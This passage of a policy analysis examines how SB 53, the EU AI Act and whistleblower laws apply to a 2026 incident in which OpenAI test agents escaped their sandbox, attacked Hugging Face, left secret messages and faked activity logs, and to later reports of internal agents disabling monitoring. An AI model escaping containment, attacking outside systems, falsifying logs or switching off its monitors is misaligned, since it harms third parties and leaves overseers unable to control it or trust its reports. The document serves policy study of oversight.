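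The incident is a good test of SB 53 because it happened during internal testing, when developers have to publish very little. The California Legislature says in the act that officials need timely incident reports so that they can respond if models develop advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". Reporting that agents attacked an outside company without being told to would serve that purpose well, but such an attack fits the act's definition of a critical safety incident much less well.

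### The four categories applied to the incident

Arnold and Llerena compared the facts known in July with SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Three of the categories (stolen weights, loss of control and catastrophes) require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no one was reported hurt, and the financial harm was limited.

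The fourth category, deception, applies only when a model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena saw arguments both ways on the first condition. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to cheat on its test, but arguably they were just using every available means to solve the task. Public reports in July did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on looks like deception on almost any definition,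 so the first condition is now easier to meet than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

Commentators disagree about the second condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They say OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, not to produce an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. On KQED's reading, a developer could leave almost any deception during testing unreported.

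Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition would be the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking can make a model's actions more harmful, but so can most improvements in AI, and this intrusion fell far short of causing mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A lawyer for the state could reply that the condition requires only risk, not actual harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control, and the July agents did both, though on a small scale. But the developer is the first to judge whether that amounts to a material increase in risk, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't.

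Arnold and Llerena also object to the test's structure. A developer may need a full investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or whether the risk has risen, but incident reports are meant to produce that kind of information.

State officials agreed that OpenAI did not have to report. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so his statement does not settle how the office would treat the evidence of falsified logs.

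Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the definition also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument about whether a small intrusion was evidence of a large risk.

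### What became public anyway

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would only have had to send the state a brief, confidential report. The public learned more, and probably sooner, than the law would have guaranteed.

But that depended on the victim noticing. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to KQED. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the agents had entered the systems of a company with weaker monitoring, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, and it would have been under less pressure to say anything.

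In July, KQED found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. It warned that the other developers' silence did not show that their models had stayed contained. By early September, Mission Local could also cite disclosures by Meta and a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. It wrote that SB 53 had not covered these incidents either.

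OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access voluntarily and set the limits of that access. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security failures, or how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired them. As a result, the investigators could explain a good deal about the agents' behaviour in their independent report, but much less about the company's.

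Arnold and Llerena listed questions of the second kind in July, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. The Attorney General has since offered answers to some of them, alleging in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. No court has yet tested these allegations.

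OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. According to Xinhua, the company announced more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that in November a spokesperson also described a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. These measures change how OpenAI conducts research, since they affect the conditions in which staff can run experiments on unreleased models.

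SB 53's reporting duty is unlikely to have caused these changes, because officials had said publicly that it did not apply. Other laws may have contributed. Fifteen state attorneys general had threatened OpenAI with action on 3 August, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena two days before the company's report. But OpenAI's agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, which gave it a strong reason to improve its test environments, and it would probably have done so even without pressure from officials.

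### The attorneys general

The fifteen attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, came from states with no frontier AI law. In their letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they relied instead on consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they said the company might have violated. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including those on any earlier intrusions by its agents and any concerns staff had raised about safeguards for testing.

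They also demanded that OpenAI stop internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks, until it showed that it could run them safely. SB 53 gives officials no power to make such a demand, which would have directly stopped a kind of research. Developers use these evaluations to find out whether a model has become dangerous, and their safety frameworks commit them to running them. A company that complied would have had less chance of an accident during testing, but would also have known less about the models it was about to release.

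The letter was not a court order, and OpenAI evidently continued to assess hacking ability in some form, since it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed the letter with a subpoena on 24 August, as part of an investigation into OpenAI's oversight and safeguards.

California's Attorney General alleges in the state's own lawsuit that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

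The fines in the case could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

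### Eighty incidents and no official count

Nobody outside government can say how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California. Cal OES gives no figures on the page that links to its reporting portal, and its first summary is not due until 2027. Journalists cannot request the reports, and CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even the copies sent to legislators and the Governor might omit material to protect trade secrets.

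The best available count comes from the lawsuit, where the Attorney General states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, which leaves more than 53, or about two-thirds, undisclosed.

The published accounts do not explain what OpenAI or the state counted as a loss of control, so it is unclear whether the 80 episodes were minor or included attacks on other companies. There is no comparable figure for any other developer, so the count does not show that OpenAI's record is the worst. The Attorney General also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set of incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

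Even so, a future official count may reveal little. If none of the 80 incidents was serious enough to report, California could truthfully announce in 2027 that it had received no reports about OpenAI's models in 2026. State officials learned of the incidents through an investigation that began because an outside company had caught the agents, and SB 53's reporting system did not require OpenAI to tell them.

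### Regular summaries of risk from internal use

The reporting duty closest to research is the one to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from companies' internal use of their models. It applies even without an accident or a release, and it covers models while a company's staff are using them to build the next ones.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about models that do "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, put weaknesses into the company's code or corrupt the data for its successor. The damage could be hard to find later because the model would have helped produce the evidence that staff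 rely on.

The duty might not have covered the July incident in advance. The agents were running on models under test, and a developer could argue that testing a model is different from using it. If OpenAI had not assessed the risk, it would also have had nothing to summarise.

Outsiders know very little about how developers meet this duty, because the summaries are confidential. Since each company can propose its own schedule, outsiders also cannot tell when a summary is due. Some companies do publish facts about internal use. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development, and its estimate that the preview version made them on average four times as productive. They also cite OpenAI's statement that researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. These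 disclosures show that models are already used in research, but reveal little about the risks the companies have reported to the state.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Boone. This finding seems to belong in an internal-use summary. It also more plausibly falls outside any evaluation than the July incident does, which makes that part of the deception category easier to satisfy. But the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish it, and cannot find out whether the company had already told the state.

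The act does not specify what a summary must contain. For example, one company might write that it assessed its internal use during the quarter and considers the risk low. Another might write that agents made 60% of the changes to its training code, that a person reviewed one change in ten, that the longest unsupervised run lasted three days, and that its monitors missed four of 20 planted attempts to evade them. Both would arguably be summaries of an assessment, but an official could act only on the second.

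Charnock and colleagues propose contents that the law leaves out. The first two columns of the table list their categories and some of their examples, and the third relates each category to the July incident.

| Category | What a developer would report | What it might have shown before July |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, share of internal computing used by these models | That an unreleased model was better at hacking than any public one |
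| Usage | Tasks, length of time agents run without human direction, share of training-pipeline changes that an expert reviews | How long agents could act before a person checked their work |
| Safeguards | Monitoring systems, attempts to defeat them, tests for misaligned behaviour | Whether monitors could catch agents that falsified their logs |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour | What staff were supposed to do about the irregular activity in May |

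They accept that such reports carry risks. A rise in the share of computing devoted to internal research could reveal a company's strategy to competitors and push them to speed up their own work. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, bypass them. They would therefore publish only general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They also suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, but warn that the strongest models may soon score too high on current benchmarks for the results to be informative.

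More detail would help only if it reached people who could use it. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, since unreleased models are a likely source of information about national security. In their view, the federal government will often be better placed to respond, and a report that stays in a state agency with limited authority imposes most of the burden of reporting with little of the benefit.

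### The European duty to report serious incidents

The EU's definition comes closer to covering the July incident. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. One death or serious harm to one person's health is enough, as is serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, expressly including cyberattacks.

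In Europe, the argument over an event like the one in July would therefore be mostly about whether the breach was serious. The developer would not need to decide whether its model had been deceptive or whether a catastrophe had become more likely, but it could still argue that access to five datasets was not serious harm. It is also less clear how far the duty covers unreleased models, because the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market.

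European reports are confidential too, so the public would not have learned about the incident directly from them. The Commission also had no power yet to fine OpenAI when the incident happened. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows the Commission to share such information with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. The US government could learn about an incident at an American company that way.

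The EU's code requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the company has used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues note that the code, like California's SB 53, does not specify what information about internal use the company should give.

### From the incident to the next bills

Supporters of SB 53 had expected incident reports to provide evidence for later laws. After the July incident, that evidence came without a required report, from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, outside investigators and the Attorney General. SB 53 mainly contributed a definition that legislators could now see was too narrow.

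Governor Newsom of California acted first. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, he asked state agencies whether four possible changes to the law were technically feasible and likely to work, with recommendations due by 16 November. One would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those developers had recently disclosed. The others would place independent verifiers inside large developers, have outsiders verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and require a tested way of shutting down a frontier model. The order itself made none of these changes.

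The Governor of California published the recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also go beyond the four topics in the order by proposing a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. The recommendations are advice, and most would need legislation.

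On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, that take up many of these ideas. Neither imposes any duty on developers unless it becomes law, and either could change a great deal or fail. The Legislature begins substantive work on them in January 2027, under a new governor, Xavier Becerra. A federal law overriding state rules on AI development could also displace them.

AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from her office, says that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year had to be reported. The table compares the bill with current law on the points that matter most for testing and internal use.

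| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable in cases like those of summer 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Only as the developer's framework provides | Required |
| Outside oversight of large developers | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in the company |
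| Test for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

The required assessment would probably affect research more than the shorter deadlines would. A developer could no longer avoid writing a summary by skipping the assessment, and staff would have to finish it before using a new model in their work. Embedded evaluators would address a different weakness. The July incident came to light because a victim was alert, whereas an evaluator inside OpenAI might have asked about the irregular activity in May. However, the evaluator might not have understood what the activity meant, since OpenAI's own staff apparently did not.

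According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1, provided legislators fix some technical problems, and says it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would go much further by regulating research directly. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the computing power companies use to build more capable systems.

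Other provisions would affect daily research. Mowshowitz's summary lists minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before staff can use a new model for AI research, and possible limits on how fast capabilities may advance. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the Office of Emergency Services could restrict the deployment of frontier models and require companies to do more research into the models' risks. White quotes Becker as saying that AI is "just moving too fast" and that competition between developers is taking priority over safety checks. Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both bills.

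Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 could seriously slow progress in capabilities, and is meant to. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried about officials applying it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger of AI improving itself is urgent enough to take that risk. He also reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator known for working at OpenAI, likes AB 1 but worries about limits that apply to a share of a company's computing power.

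If the state limits the share of computing power a company can use for research and development, the company could comply without doing less research. Suppose the limit is 40%, and a company with 100 units uses 60 for research, 30 for customers and 10 for safety. It could cut research to 40 units, or it could buy 50 more units and use them all to serve customers. Research would then use 60 of 150 units, which is exactly 40%. A rival with fewer customers could not do this so easily. An absolute limit would avoid the problem, but officials would have to choose the right number and keep changing it as computers and training methods improved.

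Either kind of limit would also require a workable way to tell safety research from capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a company near its limit would have good reason to call it safety research. The independent evaluators would have to judge such cases every month.

Even without the limits, the monthly reports would give outsiders a regular, verified record of what developers use their computing power for, which they have never had from SB 53. A shift from capabilities research to safety research would appear in a company's next report.

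## Whether protection for whistleblowers has changed what staff can do

OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. A developer's staff could often raise the alarm earlier, because they see weak monitoring and skipped tests before outsiders do. SB 53 protects some staff who speak up, though legislators narrowed the protection in the last days before the bill passed.

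### Whom the law protects

California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, bars employers from punishing any employee who reports a breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 created new duties for developers, so this protection also covers any employee who reports a breach of those duties, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a skipped step in the developer's framework. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes this as the act's main success.

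SB 53 also protects reports of some dangers even when the company has broken no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", which the law defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

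A covered employee can take such a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list, and LawAI warns that members of Congress may not count as a federal authority. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Employees can still report a breach of the law to the office under the older statute.

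SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's investigation and response. LawAI points out two weaknesses. The act doesn't stop a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a small team can use the channel. And an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation, so someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use it properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

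An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a judge for a temporary order against the employer. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered staff into silence. The state's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the act's publishing and reporting rules.

### An evaluator and an engineer

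Two hypothetical employees of a large developer illustrate what the late amendments changed. One is an evaluator who tests whether models can evade monitoring, and the other is an engineer who makes training runs faster. Both discover that a new model, already in wide use inside the company, can switch off the software that monitors it. They think the model could carry out a major cyberattack without anyone noticing, but their managers tell them to drop the subject.

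If the company promised in its framework to test the monitoring before internal use and never did, the evaluator and the engineer can both report a breach of the law. SB 53 protects the evaluator, and California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer.

If the framework contains no such promise, SB 53 still protects the evaluator for telling the Attorney General about the danger, but probably not the engineer, because making training faster is not a safety job. According to the California Legislature's summary, an earlier version of the bill protected any employee who reported a "critical risk", which would have included the engineer. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts also protected contractors and board members, and that the decisive changes came between 2 and 5 September 2025.

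Who counts as covered is less clear than the example suggests. The whistleblower section has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. LawAI notes that anyone who works on information security might therefore be covered. A court could instead limit coverage to the team responsible for catastrophic risks. Until a court rules, some employees can't be sure whether they are covered.

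Companies had an argument for protecting fewer people. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, some might use the protections unfairly, and that developers wanted to protect their trade secrets. But the act already limits the risk to trade secrets, because it permits disclosure only to officials and certain people inside the company, and exempts employees' reports from the public records law. It's also hard to see why the engineer would be more likely than the evaluator to abuse a confidential report to the Attorney General.

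SB 53 can protect an employee before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press states otherwise. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition only determines which employees are covered. The danger an employee reports need only be foreseeable, though it must be large enough to meet the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack fell far below that threshold, so an employee who foresaw it would have qualified only if they had good reason to expect something much worse.

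### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's original RAISE bill would have protected employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act left this out, but staff in New York may not be worse off, because the state's general labour law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that danger to a single person can be enough. The engineer in the example would have a better claim in New York than in California.

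In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces an imminent danger. Unlike SB 53, it also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

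From 2 August 2026, under the timetable as adopted, the EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. It does not protect staff who report a danger that breaks no rule. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. The larger limitation is that many of the relevant staff work in California, where a European right against retaliation would be difficult to enforce.

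No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest proposal so far and adds that it would forbid companies to make staff agree in advance to settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration.

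| | SB 53 and California's general law | New York's general law | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors protected | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the 2026 amendment |
| Danger that breaks no law | Covered employees only, and only catastrophic risks | Substantial and specific danger | No, unless the danger amounts to a breach of EU law | Substantial and specific danger |
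| Status | In force | In force | In force; extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Proposed |

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Neither version was law when they wrote in August. Grassley's separate bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

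### What staff have done so far

The best-documented lawsuit concerns events before SB 53 took effect. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a complaint that Devin Kim, a former engineering leader at xAI, filed in a California court in June. Kim says that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. He accuses xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, of retaliation and wrongful discharge. Neither company immediately commented, and the allegations remain unproven.

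Kim relied on legal protections other than SB 53, so his lawyers had to connect his warnings to other laws. They argued that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. AI Directory reports a further allegation that Ba tried to avoid testing required by European rules. California's general whistleblower law covers breaches of American law, so a breach of the European rules might not have been enough on its own.

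An engineer in Kim's position today could make a simpler argument under SB 53, which Kim could not use himself. If xAI skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the company would be violating California law, and any employee could report it.

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, after the act took effect. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired her within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI says the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accuses her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if her account is correct, SB 53 may not help her, because its catastrophic risks do not include harm to children from a chatbot. She would need to show that she had reported a breach of some law.

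A resignation had more political effect than either of these disputes. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies' race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said the resignation was the main reason three senators from both parties began negotiating an AI safety bill. SB 53 does not protect public statements like Coxon's warning. The warning also concerned an industry-wide race, which no company's framework forbids.

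Staff spoke out in this way before any of the laws existed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

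SB 53 would have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem. A developer can no longer make a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General. But Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and the act does not expressly forbid a contract that stops former staff from doing that.

Companies' written policies also changed before the law did. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers for its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. That finding is a useful baseline, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their policies. It requires them to tell covered staff about their rights and to run a channel for raising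 concerns, so a company could improve its protection without outsiders knowing.

California has also had to prepare to receive reports. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert. That could matter a good deal, because officials can do little with a report that a model is evading its monitors if they can't tell whether it is plausible. LawAI also criticises the law for not guaranteeing that reports to the state stay confidential. This criticism is partly mistaken, because covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

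### How the possibility of a report could change research

Whistleblower protection can change research by helping staff report problems. For example, an evaluator might report a skipped test, prompting the state to investigate and the company to run the test. This would leave a record, though it may be confidential for years.

Protection can also deter managers, even when each employee is unlikely to speak up. Suppose ten people know that a manager plans to leave a bad test result out of a system card, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 8%, the chance of at least one report rises to 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. Given that risk, the manager may well decide to publish the result.

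If a manager includes a result in a system card for fear of a whistleblower, nobody files a report and the company breaks no law. Readers can't tell that the result would otherwise have been left out, and the manager is unlikely to write down the reason. The Attorney General's annual summaries of employees' reports would not show the change either.

The manager could also tell fewer people. If only three staff know about the result, the chance of a report falls to about 22% (1 − 0.92^3), lower than before the law protected anyone. Companies already restrict access to sensitive research for commercial and security reasons, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when the motive was to avoid a report. Telling fewer people would also be bad for safety research, because fewer colleagues could spot an error or suggest a remedy.

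Because SB 53 defines covered employees narrowly, an anonymous survey could compare covered and uncovered staff at the same company. It could ask whether they would report a serious danger, and whether managers had recently changed a decision after someone objected. If covered staff became more willing to report while their colleagues did not, the law would be a likely cause. The survey would need to ask about dangers that don't involve breaking the law, since both groups are protected when they report a violation.

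### Evidence from corporate fraud

Researchers know more about whistleblowing in corporate finance, where they can count frauds that came to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, 7%.

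Financial rewards seemed to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In health care, a federal law often lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many employees stayed silent or how many frauds managers decided not to commit.

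Philip Berger and Heemin Lee looked for the second of these effects in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The federal rewards changed less for some companies, which already faced a similar threat under state laws through the pension funds that owned their shares. Berger and Lee estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to this group. This is the best evidence here that the prospect of a report can change managers' behaviour, but the law it studied pays whistleblowers.

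SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and a reward on the SEC's terms would be small. The SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, which is the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Even if that fine qualified, the SEC's maximum rate of 30% would yield $300,000, or about 15% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

Protection without a reward may still help. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety after increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. By the same reasoning, a law that makes retaliation less likely or less damaging should lead to more reports. But an AI researcher with valuable unsold shares could lose much more than unemployment benefits would replace, and SB 53 has no specific provision about shares.

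The internal channel may be more promising than its lack of publicity suggests. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from internal reporting systems at American public companies. Companies whose staff used the systems more tended to have fewer lawsuits and lower government fines later. The systems did not necessarily cause the difference, because better-run companies may encourage more reports. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high number of reports at an AI developer as a sign of trouble.

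In finance, as in AI laboratories, insiders know things that investors and regulators do not, and a company can profit by hiding them. The comparison is weakest on what insiders report. An accountant who finds invented revenue can point to a false number and a law against it, while an AI evaluator often has a judgement about what a model might do, with which colleagues who have seen the same results may honestly disagree. Reports that a company skipped a promised test are more like reports of accounting fraud, because there are records to check. The findings from finance should therefore apply better to reports of framework breaches than to warnings about catastrophic risk.

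None of these studies measured innovation. *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (2014), by Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian, came closer by comparing patents across American states as their courts adopted limits on firing at different times. It found that companies produced more patents, and more influential ones, after some of these limits took effect. Its explanation was that staff take more risks in research if an employer can't dismiss them to avoid sharing the rewards.

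The increase came mainly from rules against firing people in bad faith. Rules against firing people for reasons that offend public policy, such as refusing to break the law, are closer to whistleblower protection and had less effect. The study therefore gives little reason to expect SB 53 to speed up research, but it also counts against the idea that protecting staff from dismissal must slow research down.

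## Whether research has changed in speed, place or openness, and why

Critics of the disclosure laws predicted that research would slow, move elsewhere or become more secretive. Developers' conduct in 2026 offers some evidence on each point, but federal orders, security incidents and rivalry affected the same few companies in the same months.

### The pace of research and releases

Frontier research sped up in SB 53's first year. Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the acceleration began around the summer and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

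OpenAI's major releases also came closer together. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra followed about 13 months later. OpenAI chooses its own version numbers, so a better measure would be how long developers take to achieve a given gain on a fixed set of tests.

These figures make a large slowdown since 2025 unlikely, but research might still have been faster without the law. Suppose a developer would have cut the time between releases from 26 weeks to 13, and the law's paperwork adds a week. The gap would be 14 weeks, about 8% longer than without the law, but outsiders would see only that releases came nearly twice as often as before. To find the delay, a researcher would need the company's internal schedules, which might show that a finished model was held back until a document was ready.

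### Launches in Europe and the location of research

Companies were delaying European launches before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months after its American launch in 2023, because the Irish privacy regulator had raised concerns. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from European users in 2024, mainly because of uncertainty about privacy law. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU nearly three months after its American launch.

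OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, less than a week after the new duties began. One launch proves little, especially as the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. A fair test would compare the gap between American and European launches before August 2025, after it, and again after fines became possible in August 2026. It would also separate models from products such as video generators, which raise other legal problems.

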